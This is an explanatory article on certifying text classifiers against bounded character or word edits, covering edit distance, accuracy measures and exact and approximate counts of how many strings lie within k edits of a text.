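# How edit-distance neighbourhoods grow, and how many character edits a text classifier can be certified against

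## What does it mean to certify a text classifier against k edits?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort news articles by topic or film reviews into positive and negative. Many classifiers are neural networks, and small changes to the text, sometimes a single typo, can flip their labels. Spammers have good reason to look for such changes, and researchers call the resulting texts adversarial examples.

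Certification is an attempt to rule out adversarial examples by proof. A certificate against k edits is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every text that can be made from the original with at most k small changes. The edit budget, k, is the maximum number of changes the adversary can make.

### Edits, edit distance and the edit ball

An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one symbol, usually a single character. The edit distance between two strings, also known as the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give the usual recursive definition, which doubles as a way to compute it:

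- If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other.
- If both strings begin with the same symbol, drop that symbol from both. The distance stays the same.
- Otherwise spend one edit on the first symbol, in each of the three possible ways (delete it, insert the symbol that the other string has there, or substitute one for the other). Work out the remaining distance in each case and keep the smallest total.

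"Great" and "grate" share their first two letters, so only "eat" has to be turned into "ate". Deleting the "e" leaves "at", which needs only a final "e", for a total of two edits. Replacing the "e" with "a" leaves "at" to turn into "te", which takes two more edits, for a total of three. Inserting an "a" in front leaves "eat" to turn into "te", which takes three more, for a total of four. The edit distance is the smallest of these totals, 2.

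Edit distance is symmetric, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, because a deletion undoes an insertion and one substitution undoes another. The symmetry fails if the adversary may delete but not insert, or the reverse. Terminology also varies. Coding theorists such as Bar-Lev, Etzion and Yaakobi (2022), in *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter*, use "Levenshtein distance" for insertions and deletions only, and "edit distance" when substitutions are also allowed. Under their convention, "cat" and "cut" have Levenshtein distance 2 and edit distance 1.

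The edit ball of radius k around a text is the set of all strings within edit distance k of it, including the text itself. The ball of radius 1 around "cat" contains "cat", "at", "cut" and "cart", but most of its members, such as "c#at" and "catq", are not words. The ball is finite, though its size grows very fast with k.

The ball contains every string within k edits of the original, including strings with a different meaning. "The film is now funny" is one edit away from "The film is not funny", and a certificate at k = 1 would require the same label for both. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) concede in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is a proxy, based on spelling and word order, for the changes that preserve meaning.

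### Why position-by-position comparison is not enough

The Hamming distance, a simpler measure for two strings of equal length, is the number of positions at which they differ. It can be much larger than the edit distance. Deleting the "a" from the front of "abcdef" and adding a "g" at the end gives "bcdefg", which takes two edits. But the two strings differ at all six positions ("a" against "b", "b" against "c", and so on), so their Hamming distance is 6. In a 100-character text, one deletion at the front and one insertion at the end can change all 100 positions.

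The edit distance between two strings of equal length never exceeds their Hamming distance, because substituting at every differing position turns one string into the other. A certificate for k edits therefore also covers k substitutions, but a certificate for k substitutions doesn't cover even one insertion. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work on text for this reason, since inserting a single word voids the guarantee. *CluCERT* (2025) still certifies only substitutions, using a Hamming distance counted in modified tokens (words or pieces of words).

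Much of the certification literature began with images, which have a fixed number of pixels. One can therefore treat two images as lists of numbers of the same length and measure the distance between them with a vector norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this approach does not directly apply to text, where Levenshtein distance is used instead.

### The property to prove

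A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Write $f(x)_c$ for the score of class $c$ on text $x$, and let $y$ be the class that the classifier predicts for the original text. The margin is the score of $y$ minus the score of its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = f(x)_y - \max_{c \neq y} f(x)_c$$

Certifying $x$ against $k$ edits means showing that the margin $m(x')$, measured for the same class $y$ throughout, is positive for every string $x'$ in the edit ball of radius $k$ around $x$. Suppose a news classifier scores an article 2.1 for sport and 0.8 for business, its next best guess, so the margin is 1.3. If even one string in the ball scores 1.0 for sport and 1.1 for business, its margin is −0.1 and no valid certificate exists for that $k$. The certified radius of a text is the largest $k$ for which a given method issues a certificate.

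### What a failed attack leaves open

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank) and its variant SST-2 contain short sentences from film reviews. AG News contains short news items sorted by topic, averaging about 38 words, and IMDB contains long film reviews, averaging about 231 words. The fake-news datasets, chiefly Kaggle's Fake-News, LUN and SatNews, contain articles labelled as reliable or unreliable. LUN articles average about 270 words and SatNews articles about 385.

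Attacking a classifier is one way to test its robustness, but an attack that fails to change the label does not prove the property above. The property must hold for every string in the ball, and an attack tries only some of them.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbouring key on the keyboard. Under those rules, the short SST sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 2,951 variants. HotFlip, a standard attack that uses a heuristic to search for damaging swaps, did not change the classifier's negative label. Running the classifier on all the variants showed that replacing "seen" with "sern" made the label positive.

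One SST classifier trained on adversarial examples classified 74.9% of test sentences correctly under the HotFlip attack, but only 25.8% under the exhaustive check. The difference means that for about 49% of the sentences, HotFlip failed to find a set of typos that changed the label, although one existed.

Better attacks come much closer to the result of an exhaustive check. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked AG News classifiers with a newer method, Charmer, allowing one character edit per text, and found that 62.20% of the texts were still classified correctly. The exhaustive check gave 62.07%, and they needed that figure to know how close the attack had come.

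### Exact, incomplete and probabilistic certificates

A certification procedure is sound if it never certifies an input when some string in the ball changes the prediction. Soundness alone is not enough, because a procedure that never certifies anything is sound. An exact procedure is preferable because it is sound and also certifies every robust input. Exhaustive verification, which runs the classifier on every string in the ball, is exact. When it does not certify an input, it has found a string that changes the prediction.

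Most practical methods give up exactness for speed but remain sound. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, for example, train classifiers whose margin can change by at most 1 per edit. If the margin on the original text is 2.5, two edits leave a margin of at least 0.5, so the text can be certified for k = 2 without checking any other string. The calculation assumes that each edit lowers the margin by the full 1, so a text with a margin of 0.4 gets no certificate even if no single edit would flip its label. When an incomplete method like this gives no certificate, that isn't evidence of an adversarial example.

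Probabilistic certificates come from randomized smoothing. In the version that Huang and colleagues use in *CERT-ED*, the base classifier labels many copies of the text, each with words deleted at random, and the majority label is the prediction. A small number of edits can change each label's share of the copies by only a limited amount, and this limit gives a certified radius. Computing the exact shares would take time exponential in the length of the text, so Huang and colleagues estimate them from samples, using 1,000 for the prediction and 4,000 for the radius, at 95% confidence.

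The 95% figure accounts for the chance of a misleading sample and is not the share of attacks the classifier withstands. Unless the sample was misleading, the certificate covers every string in the ball, including whichever one an adversary would pick. Because a misleading sample can occasionally produce a false certificate, the procedure is sound only with high probability. The guarantee applies to the voting classifier and doesn't carry over to the base classifier on its own.

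### Clean, adversarial and verified accuracy

Researchers make the same distinctions when they report results for a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still gets right after a particular attack. Verified accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and a method certifies at a given budget.

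The quantity of real interest is a fourth one, true robust accuracy: the share of inputs for which the classifier gives the correct label on every string in the ball. If an input is truly robust, every attack within the budget fails on it, so it counts towards adversarial accuracy. That makes adversarial accuracy an upper limit. If a sound method certifies a correctly classified input, the input is truly robust, so verified accuracy is a lower limit. (With probabilistic certificates the lower limit holds only up to the stated confidence.)

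Abad Rocamora and colleagues report all of these for small convolutional networks on AG News, averaged over three training runs, with edits counted in characters. LipsLev is their own certification method.

| Measure on AG News | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| Adversarial accuracy (Charmer) | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| True robust accuracy (exhaustive check) | 62.07% | out of time |
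| Verified accuracy (LipsLev) | 38.80% | 13.93% |

At one edit, the exhaustive check gives the exact robustness, which is about 23 points higher than the incomplete method can certify. At two edits, the exhaustive check did not finish, so we know only that the true figure lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. The width of such an interval depends on the certification method as well as the classifier. For the same networks at one edit, interval bound propagation (a method that carries a lower and an upper bound for every number through the network) verified only 29.10%.

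Verified accuracy should be read alongside clean accuracy, because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is stable under any number of edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues got a result close to this when they trained SST-2 classifiers with a penalty on how fast the scores can change. With the heaviest penalty, one setting reached 55.7% verified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 56.2%, and a constant answer also scores 55.7%. Without the penalty, clean accuracy was 89.0% and verified accuracy was zero.

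Papers use different terms. Huang and colleagues (2019) call clean accuracy "nominal accuracy" and the result of the exhaustive check "oracle accuracy". *AdaptDel* uses "certified accuracy", where the threshold is usually the number of strings the certificate covers rather than the number of edits.

### A budget has a unit

The meaning of a certified radius of 3 depends on what counts as one edit. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues let an edit act on a token, and in their experiments they split the text at white space, so each token is a word. Their example is a spam message with a certified radius of 3. A known attack had changed an unprotected classifier's label for this message by inserting two words, which is within the radius, so the certificate covers the altered message. *AdaptDel* also counts words, while Abad Rocamora and colleagues count characters.

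A certificate against three character edits guarantees something different from a certificate against three word edits. Replacing "good" with "awful" is one word edit but five character edits, since the two words have no letters in common, and three word edits can replace three words of any length. Word edits don't convert one for one into character edits, so we can learn very little about which classifier is more robust by comparing radii measured in different units.

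A certificate also applies only to the kinds of edit it specifies. In their 2019 experiments, Huang and colleagues allowed up to three character substitutions, each replacing a character with one from an adjacent key. Under those rules, a classifier trained specifically for verification had an exhaustively verified accuracy of 73.1% on SST. This result does not cover deleted letters.

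## How many strings lie within k edits of a text?

The exhaustive check on AG News finished at one edit but ran out of time at two, because the number of strings within k edits grows quickly with k. For a 100-character text over the 95 printable ASCII characters, each of the first few extra edits multiplies that number by several thousand.

A short formula gives the exact number of strings within one edit of a text. For two or more edits, no simple formula works for every text, but there are fairly tight lower and upper bounds, and a program can count the strings exactly for any particular text.

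Below, $n$ is the length of the text, $q$ is the number of symbols in the alphabet and $r$ is the number of runs in the text. A run is a maximal block of identical consecutive symbols, so "good" has three runs: "g", "oo" and "d".

### One edit

A substitution keeps the length at $n$, an insertion raises it to $n+1$ and a deletion lowers it to $n-1$. Two different kinds of edit therefore can't produce the same string, so we can count the strings from each kind separately and add the results.

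Substitutions are the easiest edits to count. Each of the $n$ positions can take $q-1$ new symbols, and each choice gives a different string, so a single substitution can produce $n(q-1)$ strings.

Insertions need more care. There are $n+1$ places to insert a symbol (before each existing symbol, and at the end) and $q$ symbols to choose from, but $(n+1)q$ is too many. Inserting an "a" just before the "a" in "cat" gives "caat", and so does inserting it just after. To count each string once, never insert a symbol directly before a copy of itself, since inserting it after the copy has the same effect. This leaves $q-1$ choices before each of the $n$ symbols and all $q$ choices at the end, so the number of distinct insertions is

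$$n(q-1) + q = 1 + (n+1)(q-1).$$

Deletions also produce duplicates. Deleting either "o" from "good" gives "god", because both belong to the same run of identical symbols. Deleting from two different runs always gives two different strings, so deleting one symbol from a string with $r$ runs can produce exactly $r$ distinct strings. For "good" they are "ood", "god" and "goo".

Adding the three counts, plus one for the unedited text, gives the size of the edit ball of radius 1:

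$$M = r + (2n+1)(q-1) + 2$$

With a 26-letter alphabet, 180 strings lie within one edit of "cat": 75 from substitutions, 101 from insertions, 3 from deletions, and the word itself. The formula gives the same count: $3 + 7 \times 25 + 2 = 180$.

A 100-character text over a 95-character alphabet has 9,400 substitutions, 9,495 insertions and between 1 and 100 deletions. Counting the text itself, the total lies between 18,897, when the text is one character repeated 100 times, and 18,996, when no two adjacent characters are equal. At one edit, the wording of the text affects the total only through the number of runs, which changes it by at most about half a percent. Everything else depends only on $n$ and $q$.

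### Several insertions, or several deletions

With $t$ insertions and no other edits, the number of distinct results is still the same for every text of length $n$. Bar-Lev and colleagues give the formula, which is due to Levenshtein:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{n+t}{i}(q-1)^i$$

The number of strings of a given length that can be made from a text by insertions alone doesn't depend on which symbols the text contains. A longer string can be made this way exactly when it contains all the text's symbols in the right order, possibly with gaps. To check this, we can read the longer string from left to right, looking for the first symbol of the text, then the second, and so on. At every step of the search, exactly one of the $q$ symbols advances it and the other $q-1$ don't. The text determines only which symbol that is, so the number of ways to complete the search is the same for all texts of the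 same length.

So it is enough to count the strings for the easiest text, $n$ copies of "a". A string of length $n+t$ contains $n$ copies of "a" as long as at most $t$ of its symbols are something else. There are $\binom{n+t}{i}$ ways to place $i$ other symbols and $(q-1)^i$ ways to choose them. Summing over $i$ gives Levenshtein's formula. For example, two insertions into any three-letter word, with 26 letters available, produce $1 + 125 + 6{,}250 = 6{,}376$ strings. Two insertions into any 100-character text, with 95 characters available, produce about 45.5 million.

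Deletions behave differently. The number of distinct results of $t$ deletions depends on the text, and the number of runs doesn't settle it once $t$ is 2 or more. It does give limits, which Bar-Lev and colleagues also report:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{t} \binom{r-t}{i} \;\le\; \text{distinct results of } t \text{ deletions} \;\le\; \binom{r+t-1}{t}$$

At $t = 1$ both sides equal $r$, as they should. At $t = 2$ they separate. The strings "abab", "abcd" and "aabbccdd" all have four runs, for which the limits are 4 and 10:

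- Two deletions from "abab" leave only "aa", "ab", "ba" or "bb". Removing any two neighbouring letters leaves "ab", so three of the six possible pairs of deletions coincide.
- Two deletions from "abcd" leave six different strings, one for each pair.
- Two deletions from "aabbccdd" leave ten different strings. Six come from taking one letter out of each of two runs, and four from removing a whole run.

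Repetition lowers the count because different deletions can produce the same string. This happens with single deletions in long runs and with pairs of deletions in alternating patterns like "abab". Among strings of a given length, the one that cycles through the whole alphabet in order gives the largest number of distinct results, a theorem that Bar-Lev and colleagues credit to Hirschberg and Regnier. For 100 characters and two deletions, the calculated maximum is 4,950. Two insertions give far more results, 45.5 million, because each insertion also involves choosing which symbol to add.

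### One deletion plus one insertion

A budget of two edits also allows one deletion and one insertion. The result has the same length as the original, though it may differ from it at many positions, as "bcdefg" does from "abcdef". Bar-Lev and colleagues study the set of strings reachable in this way, including the original itself. They give a formula, from earlier work, for its exact size:

$$r\,\big(n(q-1)-1\big) + 2 - \sum_{i} \frac{(s_i-1)(s_i-2)}{2}$$

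The $s_i$ are the lengths of the text's maximal alternating segments. An alternating segment is a stretch in which two different symbols alternate, such as "202", and it is maximal if extending it in either direction would break the pattern. A single symbol counts as a segment of length 1.

Their example is the string 1120212 over the alphabet {0, 1, 2}, so $n = 7$ and $q = 3$. It has six runs (11, 2, 0, 2, 1 and 2). Its maximal alternating segments are 1, 12, 202 and 212. Only the last two, which have length 3, contribute, and they each add 1 to the sum. The size is $6 \times 13 + 2 - 2 = 78$.

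The formula is easier to understand if one counts the same strings step by step:

1. There are six distinct deletions, each leaving a string of six symbols.
2. Each of those has $1 + 7 \times 2 = 15$ distinct insertions. One of the 15 restores the original, which leaves 14 others.
3. That makes $6 \times 14 = 84$ results, or 85 with the original.
4. Some of these are duplicates. Swapping two neighbouring symbols is possible in two ways: move the left one to the right, or move the right one to the left. There are five places where one run meets the next, so five swaps appear twice.
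5. Two more duplicates come from the alternating segments. To turn 202 into 020, one can delete the first 2 and insert a 0 at the end, or delete the last 2 and insert a 0 at the front. The same goes for 212 and 121.

Removing the seven duplicates leaves 78.

The third step also explains why this count grows with the square of the length. There are up to $n$ places to delete and, independently, about $n$ places to insert, so there are roughly $rn(q-1)$ results. A single substitution is the special case in which the insertion goes where the deletion was. This leaves only one position to choose, so the number of substitutions, $n(q-1)$, grows in proportion to $n$.

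Runs affect the count much more here than they did for a single edit. Applying the formula to a 100-character text over an alphabet of 95 characters gives 9,401 strings if the text is one repeated character, and up to 939,902 if no two neighbouring characters are equal. When the text is one repeated character, deleting any copy gives the same string, so the only results are the 9,400 single substitutions and the original.

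Still, even 939,902 is a small part of the two-edit ball. One deletion and one insertion involve choosing only one new symbol, while two substitutions or two insertions involve choosing two. About 44 million strings lie within two substitutions of the text.

### The smallest ball

If a text is one symbol repeated, we can count its edit ball exactly for any $k$. Suppose the text is $n$ copies of "a", and another string has length $m$ and contains $j$ symbols other than "a".

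If $m$ is at least $n$, the edit distance is the larger of $m-n$ and $j$. Reaching the right length takes at least $m-n$ insertions, which can also supply up to $m-n$ of the other symbols. Each remaining one takes one substitution. The string is therefore in the ball exactly when its length is at most $n+k$ and at most $k$ of its symbols are not "a".

If the string has a shorter length $n-d$, it takes $d$ deletions to reach that length. Deleting copies of "a" doesn't produce other symbols, so each of the $j$ other symbols takes a substitution, and the distance is $d+j$. The string is in the ball when $j$ is at most $k-d$.

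Counting the strings of each length gives

$$\sum_{m=n}^{n+k}\;\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}(q-1)^j \;+\; \sum_{d=1}^{k}\;\sum_{j=0}^{k-d}\binom{n-d}{j}(q-1)^j.$$

The first part covers strings at least as long as the text, and the second covers shorter ones. At $k = 1$ the formula reduces to $(2n+1)(q-1) + 3$, which agrees with the one-edit count for a text with a single run.

No text has a smaller ball than a unary text of the same length, meaning one made of a single repeated symbol. Charalampopoulos, Pissis and colleagues (2020) proved this for every length, alphabet and $k$ in *Unary Words Have the Smallest Levenshtein k-Neighbourhoods* (the neighbourhood is the edit ball), settling a conjecture that Dufresne had posed at a workshop the year before. The formula is therefore a lower limit for every text, and no better lower limit can be given in terms of $n$, $q$ and $k$ alone.

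For $n = 100$ and $q = 95$, the calculation gives 18,897 strings at $k = 1$, about 134 million at $k = 2$ and about 562 billion at $k = 3$. Every 100-character text has at least this many strings within $k$ edits.

The table compares the number of strings within two edits of "aaa" and of "cat", over 26 letters, to show where a text with different letters has more neighbours than one that repeats a single letter. Both columns are calculated, the one for "cat" by going through its possible alignments with strings of each length.

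| Length of the edited string | Within two edits of "aaa" | Within two edits of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 51 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,951 | 2,001 |
| 4 | 3,851 | 5,726 |
| 5 | 6,376 | 6,376 |
| Total | 12,230 | 14,206 |

The last row before the total is the same for both words, as Levenshtein's insertion formula requires. At length 3, a deletion and an insertion can turn "cat" into only 50 strings that two substitutions can't reach. These are "at" followed by any letter except "t", and "ca" preceded by any letter except "c".

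Most of the difference comes from strings of length 4, where the edits are one insertion and one substitution. Inserting an "x" at the front of "aaa" and replacing the last letter with "y" gives "xaay". Replacing the first letter with "x" and adding a "y" at the end also gives "xaay". The same two pairs of edits turn "cat" into two different strings, "xcay" and "xaty", because the letters left in the middle differ. In a text made of one repeated symbol, an insertion and a substitution can swap positions without changing the result.

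### An estimate for other texts

For texts other than a single repeated symbol, a rough argument gives an estimate. If there are $M$ strings in the one-edit ball, then someone who makes $k$ edits in succession has about $M$ options each time, so there are about $M^k$ sequences of edits. The order usually doesn't matter, since fixing a typo at the start and then one at the end gives the same text as fixing them the other way round. Dividing by the number of possible orders, $k!$, gives

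$$\frac{M^k}{k!}.$$

For the 100-character text, with $M$ close to 19,000, the calculation gives about 180 million strings at $k = 2$ and 1.1 trillion at $k = 3$.

This is an estimate, not a bound. It ignores that different edits often lead to the same string, which makes it too high, but it also ignores that an insertion lengthens the text and so adds options for the next edit. For a fixed text and a large enough $k$, the estimate fails because $k!$ eventually outgrows $M^k$, while the ball never shrinks.

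The estimate is quite crude for short texts. For "cat" at $k = 2$ it gives $180^2/2 = 16{,}200$, about 14% above the exact count of 14,206. Any two edits to a three-letter word are close together and often interfere with each other. Most pairs of edits are far apart in a 100-character text, so the estimate should be much closer for ordinary text, in which few neighbouring characters are equal.

A text's wording also matters more as $k$ grows. When $n$ is much larger than $k$, the leading terms of the two formulas show that the smallest ball, which surrounds a text made of one symbol, contains about $(k+1)/2^k$ times as many strings as the estimate gives. That is three quarters at $k = 2$, half at $k = 3$ and about a fifth at $k = 5$. The factor of $2^k$ arises because each edit in a varied text can be either an insertion or a substitution, with different results. In a text of one symbol,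 only the number of insertions makes a difference, and it has just $k+1$ possible values, from 0 to $k$.

### A proved upper limit

Counting the ways to edit a text, rather than the resulting strings, gives a true upper bound. Several ways of editing may produce the same string, so the count can be too high but never too low. *Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* (Bilardi and Schimd, 2024) derives such a bound for strings of the same length as the original by counting edit scripts, which are lists of edits that turn one string into another.

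A careless count would include far too many scripts, so Bilardi and Schimd first restrict their form. Editing the same symbol twice is never necessary. For example, if a script substitutes a symbol and later deletes it, the substitution was unnecessary. The remaining edits can be put in any order, so Bilardi and Schimd put deletions first, then substitutions, then insertions, each from left to right.

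To keep the length at $n$, a script with $d$ deletions must also have $d$ insertions. If the script has exactly $k$ edits, the other $k-2d$ are substitutions. The number of such scripts is the product of these choices:

- which $d$ symbols to delete: $\binom{n}{d}$
- which $k-2d$ of the remaining symbols to substitute: $\binom{n-d}{k-2d}$
- where in the result the $d$ inserted symbols will stand: $\binom{n}{d}$
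- which new symbols to use: $(q-1)^{k-2d}$ for the substitutions and $q^d$ for the insertions.

Strings that are closer than $k$ edits must be included too. A shorter script can be padded by deleting a symbol and putting it straight back, which adds two edits without changing the result. Every string in the ball is therefore the result of some script with exactly $k$ or exactly $k-1$ edits. Adding the two counts and simplifying gives an upper limit on the number of equal-length strings within $k$ edits:

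$$(q-1)^k \sum_{d=0}^{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor} \binom{n}{d}^2 \binom{n-d+1}{k-2d} \left(\frac{q}{(q-1)^2}\right)^d$$

(Bilardi and Schimd write $k$ for the size of the alphabet and $r$ for the radius of the ball, so the formula looks different in their paper.)

For a 100-character text and a 95-character alphabet, the calculation gives at most 45.6 million strings of the same length within $k = 2$ edits and 147 billion within $k = 3$. Substitutions alone produce 43.7 million and 134 billion, so the bound is too high by at most about 4% at $k = 2$ and 10% at $k = 3$.

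Bilardi and Schimd used the bound to study the average edit distance between two random strings. It also implies that, for an alphabet of 32 symbols, a ball whose radius is 73% of the text's length $n$ contains a vanishing share of all strings of that length as $n$ grows. A ball of radius 3, though too large to list, therefore contains almost none of the possible strings.

Their bound leaves out strings of other lengths, which make up most of the edit ball. The same ordering of edits also works for the full ball, if one uses Levenshtein's formula for the insertions and drops the requirement that there be as many insertions as deletions. With $d$ deletions, $i$ insertions and up to $k-d-i$ substitutions, the size of the ball is at most

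$$\sum_{d+i\le k} \binom{n}{d} \left[\sum_{s=0}^{k-d-i}\binom{n-d}{s}(q-1)^s\right]\left[\sum_{j=0}^{i}\binom{n-d+i}{j}(q-1)^j\right].$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose which symbols to delete, the first bracket counts the substitutions in what is left, and the second bracket counts the insertions. The table compares this upper limit with the smallest ball and the estimate, for a text of 100 characters over an alphabet of 95. All the figures are calculated, and the estimate uses the largest value of $M$, which is $18{,}996$.

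| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ball (one repeated character) | 18,897 | 133.9 million | 562 billion |
| Estimate, $M^k/k!$ | 18,996 | 180.4 million | 1.142 trillion |
| Upper limit for any text | 18,996 | 180.4 million | 1.142 trillion |

The estimate $M^k/k!$ agrees with the upper limit to four figures here, so it can safely replace that limit for a text of this size at two or three edits. Between 134 and 180 million strings lie within two edits of any 100-character text, and between 0.56 and 1.14 trillion lie within three. The upper and lower limits differ by a factor of 1.3 at two edits and 2 at three, which is small compared with the several-thousand-fold increase from each additional edit.

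### What remains unknown

There is no general formula for the size of the ball for an arbitrary text and an arbitrary $k$. Even the simpler problem with equal numbers of insertions and deletions is open beyond one deletion plus one insertion. Bar-Lev and colleagues find the minimum size for any number of such pairs, but the maximum and average sizes only for one pair. They report that not much is known in general about the size for a given text. *On the size distribution of Levenshtein balls with radius one* (2022), which follows up their work, calls finding the size of these sets "a fundamental but challenging problem".

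The formula for one deletion plus one insertion suggests why the largest set is hard to find. The count rises with the number of runs but falls when there are long alternating segments. With three or more symbols, the two effects need not conflict, since "abcabc" has the maximum number of runs and no alternating segment longer than two. With only two symbols, a text has the maximum number of runs only if it alternates throughout, which makes the subtracted term as large as possible. The text with the largest set must therefore balance the two effects, and Bar-Lev and colleagues remark that the two-symbol case is, unusually for coding problems, much harder than the others.

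There has been more progress on a related set, the condensed neighbourhood, which matters in biology. BLAST, a widely used program for searching DNA and protein databases, looks for short sequences that approximately match part of a query. If a search for "cat" with one error allowed has already found "ca", it gains nothing by also looking for "cat" or "cats". The condensed neighbourhood therefore leaves out every string that begins with a shorter string in the ball. Chauve and Zhang (2025), in *On the size of the neighborhoods of a word*, proved that its size is at most

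$$\frac{(2q-1)^k n^k}{k!},$$

an upper bound that earlier researchers had conjectured.

This bound resembles the estimate $M^k/k!$, since $M$ is close to $(2q-1)n$ when $n$ and $q$ are both large, but it doesn't apply to the full ball. At $k = 1$, the bound for the 100-character text works out to 18,900, but the ball contains 18,996 strings if no two neighbouring characters are equal. The difference matters for certification because a classifier reads the whole text. It may label "ca" and "cat" differently, so a certificate has to cover both. Chauve and Zhang note that few results are known on the sizes of such neighbourhoods.

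### Counting one ball exactly

Even without a formula, we can count the strings within k edits of a particular text exactly by sorting them into groups and tracking the size of each group, without listing the strings.

Suppose the text is "ab", the alphabet has 26 letters and the budget is one edit. We can build candidate strings one letter at a time, recording each partial string's edit distance to every prefix of the text (the empty string, "a" and "ab"). Any distance greater than 1 can be recorded as "over 1", because it can never lead back to a string within the budget. If two partial strings have the same record, adding the same letters to both gives either two strings within one edit of the text or none.

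After two letters there are 676 partial strings but only five different records:

| Distance to the empty string | Distance to "a" | Distance to "ab" | Number of strings | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | "ab" |
| over 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | "aa", "ac" |
| over 1 | 1 | over 1 | 25 | "ba", "ca" |
| over 1 | over 1 | 1 | 25 | "bb", "cb" |
| over 1 | over 1 | over 1 | 600 | "cd" |

The ball contains every string within distance 1 of "ab". It has $1 + 25 + 25 = 51$ members of length 2, which are "ab" itself and the strings made by replacing one of its two letters with any of the 25 others.

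The members of length 3 come from adding one letter to the end of the strings in each group. Any of the 26 letters can follow "ab". Only "b" can follow the strings in the second and third groups, as in "acb" and "cab", which gives 25 members from each group. Adding a letter to a string in the other two groups always gives a string more than one edit from "ab". There are therefore 76 members of length 3. Including the members of length 2 and the two of length 1, "a" and "b", the total is 129, which matches the one-edit formula, $2 + 5 \times 25 + 2 = 129$.

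A Levenshtein automaton is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads a string, that accepts exactly the strings within $k$ edits of a given text. In its simplest form, described in *Universal Levenshtein Automata 2* (2021), each state consists of a position in the text and the number of edits used so far. If the symbol being read matches the next symbol of the text, the automaton can move forward without using an edit. It can also use an edit to treat the symbol as a substitution and move forward, to treat it as an insertion and stay in place, or to skip a symbol of the text as a deletion.

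This simple form can test whether a string is in the ball, but it can't count the strings in the ball. Several routes often lead to the same string, so counting routes would count some strings more than once. For example, deleting either "o" from "good" gives "god". The records in the table avoid this problem because each partial string has exactly one record, which covers all the routes to it.

The number of records stays manageable when $k$ is small. Each insertion or deletion changes the length by one, so after $m$ symbols, only beginnings of the text with lengths between $m-k$ and $m+k$ can be within $k$ edits of them. At most $2k+1$ entries in each record therefore matter, and each entry is either a number from 0 to $k$ or "over $k$", which makes $k+2$ possible values. The number of possible records at each step depends on $k$ but not on the length of the text, so doubling the length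 doubles the work.

*On the Levenshtein Automaton and the Size of the Neighbourhood* (Touzet, 2016) uses a variant of the Levenshtein automaton to count the strings within $k$ edits of a text in time proportional to the text's length. Part of the work is the same for every text, so levenshtein-exploration's *Wordborhood*, which implements Touzet's method, builds a "universal" automaton once for a given $k$ and can then load it from a file to count the strings within $k$ edits of any word.

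This approach scales poorly with $k$ because the universal automaton grows exponentially with the number of edits. Bilardi and Schimd had a similar problem when they grouped strings by their distance records to compute the average distance between random strings. They had no small limit on the number of edits that would let them shorten the records, so up to $3^n$ different records were possible. In about a week on a 32-core machine, they reached strings of 24 symbols with a two-symbol alphabet, but only six symbols with a 32-symbol alphabet.

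Exact counting takes little compute for two or three edits to a 100-character text, even though the ball contains hundreds of millions or even a trillion strings. The same grouping shortcut doesn't work for classifiers in general, because strings in a group share their distances to the text but may still receive different labels. Combining automata with a classifier's own calculations takes further work.

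## How do text length, alphabet and permitted edits change the count?

For a 100-character text over the 95 printable ASCII characters, up to 18,996 strings lie within one edit and about 180 million within two. These counts depend heavily on the length of the text and the number of symbols the adversary can type. Restricting the permitted edits changes them even more, as in the experiments where researchers checked every string for up to three typos.

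### Length and alphabet

For a fixed budget $k$, the size of the edit ball grows like a polynomial of degree $k$ in the length $n$, and likewise in the alphabet size $q$. This follows from the smallest ball and the upper limit for any text. When $n$ and $q$ are large compared with $k$, their leading terms give approximately

$$(k+1)\,\frac{(nq)^k}{k!} \;\le\; \text{size of the ball} \;\le\; 2^k\,\frac{(nq)^k}{k!}.$$

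Both sides contain $n^k$ and $q^k$, so doubling either the length or the alphabet multiplies the count by about $2^k$. Length has this effect because a text twice as long has twice as many places for each of the adversary's $k$ edits. Lengthening the text from 100 to 200 characters multiplies the estimate $M^k/k!$ by just under 2, 4 and 8 for one, two and three edits.

The table gives calculated neighbourhood sizes for three text lengths and four alphabets. The 27-symbol alphabet consists of the lower-case letters and the space, and the 256-symbol alphabet consists of the possible values of a byte. For all of Unicode, which assigns a number to each character of the world's writing systems, $q$ is 172,808, the total for version 18.0, released in September 2026 (Unicode Consortium, 2026).

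| Length | Alphabet | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | 1,088 | 592,000 | 215 million |
| 20 | 95 | 3,876 | 7.5 million | 9.7 billion |
| 20 | 256 | 10,477 | 54.9 million | 192 billion |
| 20 | Unicode | 7.1 million | 25.1 trillion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 100 | 27 | 5,328 | 14.2 million | 25.2 billion |
| 100 | 95 | 18,996 | 180 million | 1.14 trillion |
| 100 | 256 | 51,357 | 1.3 billion | 22.6 trillion |
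| 100 | Unicode | 34.7 million | 603 trillion | 7.0 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 | 27 | 53,028 | 1.4 billion | 24.9 trillion |
| 1,000 | 95 | 189,096 | 17.9 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
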